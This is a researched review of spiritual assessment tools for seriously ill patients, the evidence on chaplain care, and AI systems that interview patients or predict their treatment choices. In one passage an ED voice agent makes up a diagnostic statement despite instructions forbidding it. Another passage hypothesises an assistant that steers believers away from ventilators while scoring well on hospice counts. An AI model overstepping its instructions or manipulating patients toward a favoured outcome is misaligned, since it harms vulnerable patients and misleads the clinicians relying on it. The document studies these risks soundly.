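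The questions under E are more specific about treatment than any in FICA. The clinician can ask whether the patient worries that her beliefs conflict with her care, and whether she observes any restrictions, such as on diet or blood products. If she is dying, the clinician can ask how her beliefs "affect the kind of medical care you would like" in the coming days, weeks or months. Of all the questions in the two tools, this one is the most likely to reveal what "in God's hands" means for a decision about a ventilator.

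Maugans published SPIRIT in 1996. It is unrelated to the 2026 design framework of the same name. The letters stand for spiritual belief system, personal spirituality, integration with a community, rituals and restrictions, implications for care, and terminal events planning. The last three relate to treatment, so SPIRIT suits a patient with a serious illness better than FICA does, if the clinician has time.

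The indirect opening seems to suit patients. Sleeth and colleagues describe a study in which 101 patients at an American hospital rated ten questions drawn from HOPE, SPIRIT, FICA and FAITH, another short tool. HOPE's question about beliefs as a source of comfort and strength got the highest rating, and 60% of patients put it in their top three. Some authors in the same review complain that most of these tools assume Jewish or Christian beliefs. An Iranian expert panel selected 16 of 33 questions from four tools as suitable for Muslim patients, and seven of the 16 came from HOPE.

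### One-question screens

The best-known screening question is "Are you at peace?" *Are You at Peace?* (Steinhauser, Voils and colleagues, 2006) found that patients' answers correlated strongly with emotional and spiritual well-being. The answers correlated equally with faith and with a sense of purpose, which suggests the question works for people with and without a religion. *‘Peace’ and ‘life worthwhile’ as measures of spiritual well-being*, a study of African palliative care, recommends asking about peace and whether life is worthwhile, then having a fuller conversation with anyone who scores poorly. The *Updated Cardiovascular Prevention Guideline of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* (2019) lists a blunter question, "Do you feel spiritual pain or suffering?"

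These questions can identify a patient who needs a chaplain, but they are poor at bringing out religious values. A Jehovah's Witness who has decided to refuse red cells may be at peace, and a clinician who asked nothing else would not learn of that decision. Patients can also misunderstand the wording, like the patient in Sydney who took "at peace" to mean dead. One American palliative care team in Sleeth's review added the question to HOPE, and a chaplain read the results and arranged follow-up.

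### Comparing the tools

Lucchetti, Bassi and Lucchetti (2013), in *Taking Spiritual History in Clinical Practice*, searched 2,641 articles and found 25 tools. The three authors independently judged each tool on 16 aspects that they had chosen from the literature, then settled their disagreements by consensus. Sleeth and colleagues give the points and average times for the five highest scorers:

| Tool | Points | Minutes |
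|---|---|---|
| FICA | 13 | 4–5 |
| SPIRIT | 12 | 10–15 |
| FAITH | 12 | 5–6 |
| HOPE | 11 | 5–6 |
| Royal College of Psychiatrists | 11 | 20–25 |

Two points separate first place from last, so the order means little. HOPE lost one point for lack of validation and another for not dealing with the end of life. Sleeth's team objects to the second deduction. Their senior author, Anandarajah, created HOPE, but the objection is fair because HOPE includes a question for dying patients. Other criteria have produced different results. In a Dutch thesis from the same year, HOPE, SPIRIT and FAITH met all seven criteria and FICA met six. Lucchetti and colleagues themselves advise choosing a tool according to the setting, the patient and the time available.

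Their counts of the topics covered by all 25 tools are more useful than the scores. Twenty tools include a question about how spirituality influences the patient's life, but only four include one about medical practices the patient cannot accept, and only six deal with the end of life. A clinician could ask every question in most of these tools and learn that faith matters to the patient without learning what the patient would refuse.

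How long these tools take is also uncertain. Santos-Silva and colleagues say FICA takes about two minutes, half of the lowest figure above. The time presumably depends on how much the patient says. In one case report, a nurse helping a patient with chronic lung disease plan future care asked one or two questions from each part of HOPE, and the whole visit took 30 to 35 minutes.

### What validation has shown

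Clinicians often describe FICA as validated. The main evidence is *Evaluation of the FICA Tool for Spiritual Assessment* (Borneman, Ferrell and Puchalski, 2010), a study of 76 outpatients with solid tumours at an American cancer centre. On average, patients rated the importance of faith or belief in their lives at 8.4 out of 10. These ratings, and patients' comments, correlated closely with answers to the spiritual items in established quality-of-life questionnaires.

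GWish, the institute at George Washington University that Puchalski founded, concludes in *Monitoring Effectiveness of FICA Tool* that FICA "accurately assessed" several components of spirituality, including religion, purpose and hopefulness. The researchers had been more cautious, calling their study a pilot and asking for more evaluation in ordinary practice. Borneman's later summary for nurses, HIGN's *FICA Spiritual History Tool*, describes the data as preliminary and from one hospital.

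Bovero, Scomazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and Preliminary Assessment of the Italian Version of the FICA©*, tested the translation with 80 cancer patients in Turin whom doctors expected to live less than four months. A psychologist asked the questions, and three researchers sorted the answers into themes. Most of the patients (85%) were Catholic, but about two-thirds of the whole group did not practise their religion.

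Most of them spoke of a connection with God and prayer. Forty-seven patients (58.8%) described spirituality as a support in facing pain, illness and the related decisions, while 38 (47.5%) said it had no influence on their health or illness. Those groups add up to 85, but there were only 80 patients, so at least five must have said both. The two answers don't necessarily conflict, since someone might pray every night for strength and still choose chemotherapy purely on her oncologist's advice. A form with a single box for the answer would record only one of them.

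Some patients may also not have known what decisions they faced. Only 40 of the 80 were fully aware of both their diagnosis and their prognosis. A woman who doesn't know she is dying may never have wondered whether her faith would let her refuse a ventilator. If she says spirituality has no influence on her illness, that may be true only of the decisions she has faced so far.

Few of the Italian patients wanted staff involved in their spiritual lives. Fifty-three (66.3%) said they didn't need spiritual care, and 13 thought healthcare staff should not be involved in it. Bovero and colleagues also report that some patients thought details of their spiritual care should not be shared within the healthcare team, but don't say how many. They suggest that traditional religiosity may explain this. Elsewhere they write that patients felt the medical team should address these matters, but only 14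 of the 80 said so.

"Validated" therefore has a fairly narrow meaning. A tool has content validity if experts agree that its questions cover the subject, and construct validity if the answers correlate with other measures of the same thing, as they did in the American study. Neither shows whether the answers predict later decisions, such as whether a patient who said in March that her faith rules out "machines" will refuse a ventilator in June. To find that out, researchers would have to record patients' answers and compare them with the patients' later decisions. The American study did not do this, and the Italian researchers collected no ratings that they could correlate with other measures. None of their published themes mentions a treatment that a patient wanted or refused, although two of the patients were Jehovah's Witnesses.

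HOPE has similar support. Polish researchers regarded their translation as validated after 11 experts and 15 patients had judged it. The patients found it understandable and useful for others. Sleeth's review credits HOPE with face validity, meaning that its questions look sensible, even where a researcher had only borrowed from it to write a different tool.

Sleeth and colleagues argue that the usual statistical tests don't apply to a flexible guide to conversation. They quote the physician Daniel Sulmasy, who said in 2002 that one might as well demand validation of the way doctors ask about jobs and hobbies, though he added that valid and predictive instruments would be worth having. The argument is reasonable when the clinician treating the patient asks the questions, because she can keep talking until she understands, but it is less reassuring when an assistant asks and a doctor who never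 heard the conversation acts on the written answer.

### Guide or checklist

Puchalski writes in her guide that FICA "is not a checklist", and the European white paper repeats the warning. Patients answer out of order, or answer three questions at once, and a clinician who keeps going down the list shows that she wasn't listening. *Don't use rigid approach for spiritual assessment*, an article for clinicians, recommends using the letters as a reminder of points to cover, because an interview that follows a checklist sounds rote. Some Dutch family doctors in Sleeth's review found scripted questions unnatural.

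Experienced practitioners tend to drop the official wording. Best and colleagues give the example "What is it that helps you to cope when things are really difficult?" In their Sydney survey, they used the question "What's really important to you when times are tough?", which came from experienced palliative care doctors in Australia and New Zealand. Neither question mentions religion, so the doctor has to recognise a religious answer and ask more about it. Practitioners also raise the subject again. According to the white paper, staff should offer spiritual care more than once because a patient's first "no" may come from vulnerability.

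A list can still help. Borneman argues that going through FICA systematically makes a clinician less likely to miss something important. Sleeth's review includes a study of 146 American medical students who learned HOPE in their first year. In the written exam, 94% answered a question about it correctly. But when they interviewed people playing patients, half asked about organised religion, and only 23% asked about religious or spiritual beliefs in connection with medicine, which is the part a treating doctor needs.

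A language model would probably have the opposite problem. It can recite FICA or HOPE word for word, and a developer can make sure it always reaches the question about treatment, but a paper form can do that too. Practitioners describe the skill as responding well to what the patient says. When a patient answers the first question with "I leave it all to God", a good interviewer realises that she has begun to answer the next one and follows that up. If she doesn't want to go on, the interviewer lets her stop and perhaps tries again another day. Anyone testing an AI interviewer should therefore look at its follow-up questions, since covering all four letters shows very little about how well it responds to patients.

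Some of the questions would also need new wording. A doctor who asks how the patient would like "me, as your healthcare provider" to address spiritual issues is offering to act on the answer. An assistant cannot change the treatment plan, so it would be promising too much if it asked the same question. It could instead ask what the patient wants her doctor to know and whether she would like to see a chaplain. If she would, the assistant should arrange the visit and leave the full assessment to the chaplain.

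## Does structured asking improve care?

Even a well-worded question about faith may make no difference to treatment. To find out, researchers would have to compare the treatment of patients whose clinicians asked with that of similar patients whose clinicians didn't. Hardly anyone has done this. Most of the research is about "spiritual care", a term for any attention that health staff pay to a patient's spirituality, from a single question to weeks of visits by a chaplain.

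### The JAMA review

For their 2022 JAMA review, Balboni and colleagues screened 8,946 articles on spirituality in serious illness and included 371. They judged that 76.9% of these had a low or moderate risk of bias and set the others aside. A panel of 13 experts then rated the evidence for 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. The reviewers called the evidence strong if the median rating was at least 7, the average was at least 6.5 and the panel broadly agreed.

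According to seven of the eight statements that passed, spirituality is important to most seriously ill patients, spiritual needs are common, and patients often want spiritual care, but medical teams seldom address those needs or provide that care. Patients with unaddressed needs tend to have a poorer quality of life, and those who receive spiritual care tend to do better at the end of life. The other statement is that religion or spirituality "can play a role" in medical decisions. Eleven of the 13 panellists rated the evidence for it at 7 or 8, and nobody gave it a 9. The statement doesn't specify how often religion affects decisions or in which direction. Of the 32 better-quality studies on decision-making, 26 came from North America.

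The statement that spiritual care goes with better outcomes only just passed, with an average rating of 6.46, which reaches 6.5 only after rounding. Two statements about whether deliberate efforts work did not pass, one that spiritual care interventions often improve quality of life (average 5.8) and the other that attempts to improve the spiritual care clinicians provide have succeeded (5.2). The panel was therefore confident that patients have spiritual needs but much less sure that anyone has shown how to meet them. None of the 12 statements was about whether patients received treatment that fitted their values.

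The panel still made routine spiritual care its first recommendation. More than nine in ten members ranked it in their top three of only four recommendations.

The review also had a second panel, on spirituality and health in general. Between them, the two panels had 27 members, including doctors, nurses, chaplains, public health experts, ethicists and one advocate for patients and families. Of the 23 who answered an optional survey about their own beliefs, 21 named a religious tradition, one was an atheist and one was spiritual but not religious. The John Templeton Foundation, a philanthropy that supports research on religion and science, paid for part of the review but had no role in conducting or publishing it. Four of the 12 authors reported grants from the foundation. The authors included Puchalski, who developed FICA, and Balboni, who had led some of the main studies under review.

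The ratings could still be right despite this. The panel marked down the two statements about whether spiritual care works, which a panel determined to promote it would be unlikely to do. But a more sceptical panel might have rejected the statement that passed with a rating of 6.46.

### Support from doctors and support from congregations

Balboni's own evidence comes mostly from Coping with Cancer, the American project that also produced Phelps's findings on religious coping. Researchers interviewed patients with advanced cancer between 2002 and 2008 and followed 343 of them until they died, a median of 116 days later. They asked patients how much support for their religious or spiritual needs they received from the medical system, including chaplains, and how much from their religious community.

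*Provision of Spiritual Care to Patients With Advanced Cancer* (Balboni, Paulk and colleagues, 2010) examined spiritual support from the medical team. Patients who felt largely or completely supported had 3.5 times the odds of receiving hospice care, which focuses on comfort (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 8.12). Among patients who relied heavily on religion to cope, those who felt supported had about a fifth of the odds of receiving aggressive care, such as resuscitation (0.18, interval 0.04 to 0.79). After the patients died, caregivers rated their quality of life near death on a 30-point scale, and the average was 20.0 for supported patients and 17.3 for the others.

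Dana-Farber, the cancer institute where Balboni worked, announced in *Medical team's support of terminally ill cancer patients' spiritual needs* that supporting patients spiritually "reduced their risk" of aggressive treatment. The study cannot show that the support caused the lower risk, because it did not randomly assign patients to supportive teams. A doctor who notices a patient's faith may also be better at discussing death, and a patient who has already accepted that she is dying may find it easier to feel supported. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients but could not adjust for all of them.

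Three years later, Balboni, Balboni and colleagues reported the opposite pattern for support from clergy and congregations in *Provision of Spiritual Support to Patients With Advanced Cancer by Religious Communities*. Compared with other patients, the 43% who felt well supported by their religious community had 0.37 times the odds of receiving hospice care, 2.6 times the odds of aggressive treatment in the last week of life (interval 1.14 to 6.06) and 5.2 times the odds of dying in intensive care (1.71 to 15.60).

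The raw percentages are less dramatic. Pacific Standard's *Waiting for a Miracle* reported that about 11% of patients with little support from a religious community received aggressive treatment, compared with just over 16% of those with a lot. Before adjustment, that difference could have been due to chance. The difference in deaths in intensive care was clearer, at under 4% compared with 12%.

At the first interview, the two groups had similar preferences, with 24% of patients with strong community support and 26% of the others preferring aggressive treatment. The well-supported patients were also more likely to know that they were terminally ill, so ignorance of the prognosis doesn't explain the difference in treatment. However, fewer of them had made advance care plans.

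Balboni and colleagues suggest that congregations encourage hope for a miracle, and that members may see medicine as God's means of healing. They cite a telephone survey in the American Southeast in which 80% of 1,033 people believed that God acts through doctors. Someone who believes this might see refusing a ventilator as refusing God's help. But this explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not record what any congregation told its members.

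Spiritual support from the medical team seemed to matter most for patients who also had a supportive congregation. Of these patients, 49 had neither strong spiritual support from the team nor a conversation with a doctor about the end of life, and 15 of them received aggressive treatment. Another 27 had both, and none of them received aggressive treatment. The groups are small, and the conversation may have mattered more than the spiritual support.

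### Spiritual care visits in Haifa

*Associations Between Psycho-Social-Spiritual Interventions* (Schultz, Baziliansky and colleagues, 2023) followed 180 patients with advanced cancer at a hospital in Haifa, Israel, until they died. The study recorded visits by particular professionals, which is more precise than asking patients how supported they feel. Ninety-nine patients saw a spiritual caregiver, the study's term for a chaplain. In the last two weeks of life, 61 of the 180 had at least one treatment that the researchers classed as aggressive.

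Patients who had at least one spiritual care visit had twice the odds of avoiding such treatment (2.02, interval 1.01 to 4.02). The odds were 2.25 times as high for patients who had discussed their inner resources, such as faith, hope or prayer, with any of the professionals in the study. The association was stronger for a palliative care conversation with a doctor more than a week before death (odds ratio 4.56). Hospice use was not associated with seeing the spiritual caregiver. It was associated with a good relationship between the caregiver and the family, with an odds ratio of 10, but that estimate is very imprecise (interval 1.64 to 60.92).

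Self-selection is the main problem. Patients could decline a visit, and those who accepted may already have been inclined to forgo intensive treatment. The researchers acknowledge that they could not account for this. Patients who died quickly also had less time both to see a spiritual caregiver and to come to terms with dying. The team adjusted for the speed of the disease, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio starts at 1.01, so the association could disappear with a slightly different adjustment. They also tested many features of the visits against three outcomes, so some of the associations may be due to chance.

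Self-selection can also make spiritual care look less effective than it is. In the Brazilian study *Spiritual needs and quality of life of cancer patients*, patients who wanted the team to address spirituality had greater spiritual needs and a poorer quality of life than those who did not. If the patients who ask for help start out worse off, that difference will look like an effect of the care in a simple comparison.

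The list of aggressive treatments is also broad. Besides chemotherapy and intensive care, it includes draining fluid from around the lungs, which doctors often do to relieve breathlessness. A patient who had this done for comfort in her last days would count as having had a bad outcome.

### Trials of chaplain care

At least one substantial trial of chaplain care has used random assignment to avoid self-selection. Alexia Torke of the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana led the trial, which tested the Spiritual Care Assessment and Intervention (SCAI) with surrogates of intensive care patients who could not make decisions. A chaplain contacted each surrogate in the intervention group without waiting for a request, and visited or phoned at least four times. According to Physician's Weekly, the chaplain assessed four aspects of spirituality (meaning and purpose, relationships, transcendence and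 peace, and self-worth), then tailored care to each surrogate. The control group received the hospital's usual care.

Torke's team enrolled 192 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 128 surrogates completed the trial. It ran from August 2018 to November 2021, according to The Baptist Paper. Six to eight weeks after the patient left hospital, surrogates who had seen the study's chaplains were three times as likely to have had a clinically important reduction in anxiety. They also reported greater spiritual well-being and more satisfaction with their spiritual care.

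This is good evidence that chaplains can help frightened relatives, though a third of those enrolled didn't complete the trial. Because the trial compared chaplains with usual care, it can't rule out that regular visits from any kind person might also have reduced the relatives' anxiety. *Chaplain Family Project Trial*, the trial's registration on Veeva, argues that unmet spiritual needs may impair a surrogate's ability to make good decisions. That is plausible, but less anxiety in the surrogate doesn't show that the patient received the treatment he would have wanted.

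In the Belgian study *Healthcare Chaplaincy for Geriatric Patients* (2024), Desmet, Dezutter and colleagues interviewed 416 patients aged 65 or over in three Catholic hospitals. A chaplain then talked with 148 of them for at least 15 minutes, while the others had no chaplain visit and nothing in its place. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups. One or two days later, those who had seen the chaplain were less anxious, had fewer negative feelings, and were more hopeful and more at peace than the comparison group. Their faith and sense of meaning in life had not changed.

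The two groups differed from the start, because staff sent the chaplain to patients who seemed to need one. People in distress often feel somewhat better after a few days even without help. The interviewers had referred half of the patients who saw a chaplain, and the same small team did the second interviews, so they may have expected to hear that patients had improved. The study also doesn't show whether the benefit lasted beyond a day or two.

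Newer research extends Torke's approach to other patients and outcomes. Gazaway, Oppong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Spiritual Concerns, Needs, and Resources in Outpatient Healthcare Facilities*, noted that only 2.7% of participants in the original trial were Black. They asked six Black patients and seven professionals in Alabama about SCAI. These participants found it appropriate but wanted it to be shorter and in person. One patient, already struggling to get to her medical appointments, did not know when she could find 30 minutes for a call. *Spiritual care in the outpatient environment* (2025) is the protocol for a randomised pilot that compares an adapted version of SCAI with usual care for chronically ill older African American outpatients. The pilot mainly tests whether a larger trial would be feasible.

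Another pilot is set in intensive care. It started in June 2026 and aims to enrol 64 surrogates at two sites, according to Syfrah, a clinical trials database. UCSF's listing gives anxiety as the main outcome, but the researchers will also study how surrogates make decisions and what medical care the patient receives. With so few participants, the pilot could detect only a very large difference in treatment.

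### Asking and what follows it

An assistant can ask about a patient's faith and pass on the answer, but the studies above tested much more than that. SCAI combines contact, assessment, care and a written record, so Torke's trial cannot show how much the assessment contributed. The Belgian chaplains did not use a set list of questions. In the American cohort, a patient could have felt completely supported because a nurse prayed with her, even if nobody had asked how her faith affected her treatment.

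Asking may be a small part of what these studies measured. In *Examining Forms of Spiritual Care Provided in the Advanced Cancer Setting*, Epstein-Peterson surveyed 75 patients with advanced cancer and 339 oncology nurses and doctors about eight kinds of spiritual care. The most common kind, encouraging or affirming the patient's beliefs, accounted for 20%, and taking a spiritual history accounted for 10%.

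A 2026 review, *The Influence of Spirituality in the Care of Patients*, concluded from 24 studies that addressing spiritual needs reduced distress when done as part of advance care planning. Addressing a need involves more than asking about it, so the review doesn't show whether asking alone is enough. The review also accepted interview studies and other reviews, which are weak evidence of cause and effect.

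The closest evidence on structured conversation comes from a trial that was not about religion. In *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, researchers randomly assigned severely ill patients to structured planning or a control group. Six months later, patients and surrogates in the planning group felt less conflicted about treatment in a future emergency, but anxiety and depression were similar in the two groups. The conversation may have helped people decide without making them feel better, roughly the reverse of what the chaplaincy studies measured. Conversations about religious values might have the same effect, but nobody has shown that they do.

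Researchers could separate the effect of asking from the effect of spiritual care by randomly assigning patients to three groups. The first would receive usual care. In the second, someone would take a spiritual history and give it to the treating doctor. The third would have the history taken and then see a chaplain. Any difference between the first two groups would be the effect of taking the history and passing it on. None of the studies described here had a group like the second, the one most like what an AI intermediary would do.

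Asking can also do harm if nothing follows it. The JAMA review warns that raising the subject can distress patients, for example by reviving memories of rejection by a religious community. A chaplain who causes such distress is there to respond to it, but an assistant might uncover it at a hospital with no chaplain on duty. Torke points out that hospitals short of money are tempted to cut chaplains because chaplains bring in no revenue. The chaplaincy results are therefore a reasonable argument for an assistant that gets more patients to a chaplain, but not for one that only asks.

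### Is less treatment a good outcome?

Many of these studies count hospice as a success and intensive care as a failure. Sasser (2014), in *Spiritual Care at the End of Life*, a commentary on Balboni's 2013 results, objected that this builds a value judgment into the research. Hospice costs less, frees intensive care beds for patients more likely to benefit, and is usually more comfortable. These are valid reasons to prefer it, but people can reasonably weigh them differently. For example, Sasser writes that hospice might look like a lower-quality option to patients from minority groups with a history of poor access to care. He would instead count a case as a success if the patient took part in the decision and the doctors followed the patient's wishes.

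Researchers have some justification for counting treatments. Hospital charts record them, and nobody can ask patients after death whether they got what they wanted. If most patients want comfort, less intensive treatment will on average be closer to their wishes. In the American cohort, only 25% said at the start that they preferred aggressive treatment. But in Haifa, 56% leaned towards it on a ten-point scale, and 43% did so strongly. The two studies worded the question differently, but it would be hard to argue that the Haifa patients generally wanted less treatment.

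The average also hides religious patients who want more treatment. An earlier report from Balboni's research, described by the Harvard Gazette (2007), found that patients who considered themselves religious were more likely to want every possible measure to extend their lives. A study that counts treatments would record a good outcome even if such a patient died in hospice because nobody had asked what she wanted.

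The quality-of-life ratings in the 2013 study don't settle the question either. Patients with strong support from a religious community received intensive treatment more often, but caregivers rated their quality of life near death about the same as other patients'. This doesn't show the treatment was harmless, because more than four in five patients in each group received no intensive treatment, and harm to those who did might not show up in the group averages. The researchers also cite earlier evidence linking care near death with quality of life.

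None of the studies properly measured whether patients got the care they wanted. Balboni and colleagues recorded preferences at the start and adjusted for them, but did not report how many patients later received the treatment they had preferred. Schultz and colleagues came a little closer by testing whether patients' general attitude to aggressive treatment predicted what they received, and found no significant relationship. As in Phelps's study, some patients may have changed their minds, while others may not have got the care they wanted. If the spiritual care visits had helped patients get the care they wanted, aggressive treatment should have fallen mainly among those who wanted to avoid it, but the study doesn't report whether this happened.

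Others have called for a better measure before. In Relias Media's *High spiritual support linked to more aggressive end-of-life care*, the chaplaincy researcher George Handzo urged bioethicists to "redouble our efforts to find out what each patient and family wants". In their 2026 intensive care review, Apostolakis and colleagues call for trials that measure whether care matches patients' expressed values.

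Agreement between patients' wishes and their care is harder to measure than hospice use because researchers need a recent wish from a patient who understood her prognosis. Some patients also have no treatment preference to compare with the chart. Researchers could ask whether doctors respected the refusal to choose of someone like the 83-year-old in Belgium who left life and death to God.

A trial that judged an assistant by counting treatments could also reward it for steering patients. Balboni's 2013 paper suggests that medical teams that engage with patients' beliefs may encourage patients to adopt "less-intensive approaches". Some patients may come to see, for example, that they can hope for a miracle as firmly in hospice as in intensive care, which could be a relief if they had never thought of it. But an assistant that talked believers out of ventilators would score as well on hospice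 use as one that helped them work out what they wanted. To tell the two apart, a trial would have to record patients' wishes before and after the conversation and ask those who changed their minds what had persuaded them.

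## What have AI systems been shown to do with patients' values?

Researchers have built AI systems that interview patients about their values, search medical records for spiritual distress, predict what unconscious patients would choose, and advise the people deciding for them. Most of the tests were small, and few dealt with religion. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Palliative Care Communication* (Pinto, Santos and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, included only nine articles, four of which were themselves reviews. One of the nine suggested that chatbots could serve as spiritual counsellors.

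### Interviewing patients in the emergency department

ED GOAL-AI, the voice agent that asks older patients five questions about their care, is based on a conversation that nurses had already tried. *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*, a randomised trial with 141 patients, found that the nurses' version did not significantly increase patients' engagement in planning their care, but clinicians documented more conversations about serious illness afterwards. Since that was the benefit the trial demonstrated, what an agent puts in the record matters a great deal.

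Rahman and colleagues, a team from Northeastern University and Harvard, built the agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model that they could run locally to keep patients' answers private. They generated 500 synthetic conversations from transcripts of real ones, had clinical researchers check them, and trained the model on them. One program transcribes the patient's speech, the model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud 10% more slowly than usual.

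The 55 patients who tried the agent had an average age of 74. All spoke English and 89% were white. Twenty qualified because of a serious illness and the other 35 because of their age alone, so many may never have faced the decisions the agent was asking about. Conversations lasted four and a half minutes on average, and 46 of the 55 patients found the agent acceptable. Patients rated how well they felt heard and understood at 4.25 out of 5 for the agent and 4.49 for their doctors. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily have missed a real one.

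Six patients did not finish. One asked to stop, and clinical care interrupted another. The other four conversations failed for technical reasons. The agent kept repeating a question in two, the audio failed in one, and in the last the agent made up a diagnostic statement, although its instructions prohibited statements about diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Smit Desai, one of the researchers, called that statement "not very nice" in Northeastern Global News's *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* and said the team had to end the conversation.

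All four failures occurred among the first 23 patients. The researchers traced them to a fault in how the software stored the earlier part of a conversation, and saw no more among the remaining 32 patients after they fixed it. However, 32 conversations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 9%.

The agent also sometimes replied "I completely understand" when seriously ill patients began to cry. Clinicians learn to avoid this phrase because they have not lived through what the patient has, and to say something like "I can only imagine" instead. The reply would be worse if a patient had just said that God is testing her, because it would also suggest that she had nothing left to explain.

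None of the pilot's five questions is about religion, and Rahman and colleagues don't report whether any patient brought it up. Under the safety rules they describe, the agent refers medical questions to a clinician, but the rules don't cover a patient who asks whether refusing a ventilator would be a sin. The team is still refining the agent with clinicians, according to Desai, Zhao and Rahman in *AI workflows for serious illness conversations in ED*, so there is time to add a question about faith and a rule for referring religious questions to a chaplain.

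### Finding spiritual pain in nursing notes

A language model can also search existing staff notes for signs of spiritual distress. Masukawa, Meguro and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting spiritual pain in electronic medical records using large language models*, tested this on nursing notes about cancer patients who died in a Japanese palliative care unit in the second half of 2024. Of 6,858 notes from the patients' last three weeks, 1,808 contained at least one of the researchers' search terms. The researchers randomly selected 500 of these, covering 109 patients.

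Two researchers independently read each note, following a guideline based on an assessment sheet for nurses, and discussed any disagreements. They found spiritual pain in 56 notes (11.2%). The team then gave the same notes to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft Copilot, along with definitions of spiritual pain and example sentences, and compared the results.

Both models found all 56 notes, but Gemini flagged 167 notes in all and Copilot 228, so about a third of Gemini's flags and a quarter of Copilot's were correct. A system that used older language-processing methods had found 82% of cases, and 28% of its flags were correct. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different notes, but the newer models seem to miss fewer cases, with a similar share of false alarms among their flags.

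The researchers found that Gemini had misclassified physical decline as spiritual pain in 44 of its 111 false alarms, and delirium in 28. One of these patients had said only that he wanted to go to the restroom, and the nurse had noted that his swollen legs kept him from sitting up alone. Another was restless because she didn't know what time a friend would arrive. Masukawa and colleagues point out that losing physical abilities can cause spiritual pain, so human readers also find some of these cases difficult.

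The perfect detection rate applies only to notes that contained a search term. Nobody read the other 5,050 notes, and a patient can express despair without using any of those terms. The models were less reliable at identifying the kind of pain than at detecting it. When Gemini attributed the pain to a loss of autonomy, it was right only 19% of the time, so a chaplain would be wise to visit a flagged patient but ignore the model's explanation.

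This is a form of spiritual screening and, like the question about peace, it would miss most religious values. Masukawa and colleagues used a guideline for identifying the pain of people who feel they are losing their existence and its meaning. A man who calmly tells his nurse that God has set the time of his death and that he doesn't want a ventilator is not in that kind of pain, so even a system that applied the guideline perfectly would not flag the nurse's note.

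Models can help find religious reasons when people have written them down. In *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices*, researchers used ChatGPT-4o to sort the reasons people gave for the choices they would make on a patient's behalf. Religious beliefs were among the personal values that influenced those choices. The model used categories that humans had drawn up, and the researchers concluded that humans still needed to check its results. But the survey asked respondents for their reasons, whereas a nursing note includes a patient's religious reason only if the patient gave one and the nurse thought it worth recording.

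Other systems search for records of conversations about the goals of care. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, counted six studies of communication and documentation in which hospitals used a system with current patients. Some of these systems prompt staff to start a conversation about future care. The prompts could lead to more of these conversations without affecting whether anyone asks about faith.

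### Predicting what a patient would choose

The proposal to predict patients' choices by computer is older than language models. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model built from a survey. Thousands of people would describe themselves and say which treatments they would want in imagined situations. When a patient could no longer speak, the model would estimate her choice from the answers of people like her. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Rid and Wendler found that treatment preferences were correlated with characteristics including religious affiliation, age, gender, ethnicity and education.

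This predictor would therefore take account of religion only as a label, which by design leaves out how members of the same religion differ in their beliefs. Even the label might not change the prediction. Suppose 30% of one religious group would want a ventilator in some situation, compared with 10% of everyone else. A model that gives the most likely answer would predict "no" for both groups. Most of its predictions would be right, but it would be wrong about every member of the religious group who wanted the ventilator.

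Critics objected that such a model ignores the patient's own reasons. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version called the P4 in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). The paper begins with the case of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no advance directive. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

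Developers would build the P4 by training an ordinary language model further on material from or about this woman, a process called fine-tuning. The material could include her emails, social media posts and medical records, any answers she gave while well to questions about imagined treatments, and what her relatives say about her. Developers could give medical material more weight by repeating it more often during training. Her family or doctors would then describe the situation to the model and ask what she would choose.

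The P4 would also predict how a patient would want others to make the decision and how sure she was of her preferences. Both would matter for religious patients, such as one who does whatever her rabbi advises. A system that predicted only treatment choices would attribute to her a treatment preference she does not have.

When Earp and colleagues wrote, nobody had built a P4. The closest examples they gave were models fine-tuned on the writings of philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, which imitated the philosophers' style and arguments. Imitating how someone argues is very different from knowing whether he would accept a feeding tube. They also set a low standard for a P4. Relatives' accuracy is usually estimated at 68%, but they describe it as hovering around chance, so a P4 would need to be only somewhat better than chance.

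A believer's emails may be a poor guide to her religious values. They might show that she prays daily and thanks God for her grandchildren but never mention ventilators. The model would then have to infer her treatment decision from her devotion, using what it learned from other people's writing. It could give the majority's answer, or the answer it associates with her church, in phrases that sound like hers. Her family would find that more convincing than a statistic about Catholics, though it might be based on no more information about what she would want.

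### Tests of personalised prediction

Later versions ask people about their values directly. The medical school of the National University of Singapore is developing one as a "patient co-pilot". NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* explains that the system presents scenarios and learns how a person's priorities shift between them. Its examples of priorities are longevity, comfort, independence and burden on others, but not religion. Such a system might record a patient who wants to live until God takes her as someone who values longevity. If she believed that God had already called her, the system would then get her wishes wrong.

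NUS Medicine reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The figure apparently comes from the study by Sim and colleagues, in which participants endorsed 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, including nine they endorsed only after changing their minds. Without those nine, agreement falls to about 75%. The higher figure may be fairer for a system that helps people think, but the lower one better indicates how well the system would predict the choice of an unconscious patient, who can't reconsider after hearing the agent's reasons.

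The most direct comparison with relatives comes from an August 2026 study of a personalised predictor trained on dilemmas. Across 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, the predictor was right about the patient's choice 81.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% for surrogates alone and 61.7% for surrogates who had the system's help.

Twelve pairs is a very small sample. If each pair faced the same number of decisions, one pair accounts for 8.3 percentage points of the total, more than the whole improvement from helping the surrogates. The percentages are consistent with five decisions per pair, with the predictor right on 49 of 60, unassisted surrogates on 33 and assisted surrogates on 37. In that case, the system's help produced only four more correct answers. The 60 decisions also would not be independent tests, because a surrogate who misunderstands a patient's values will probably misjudge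 several of that patient's decisions.

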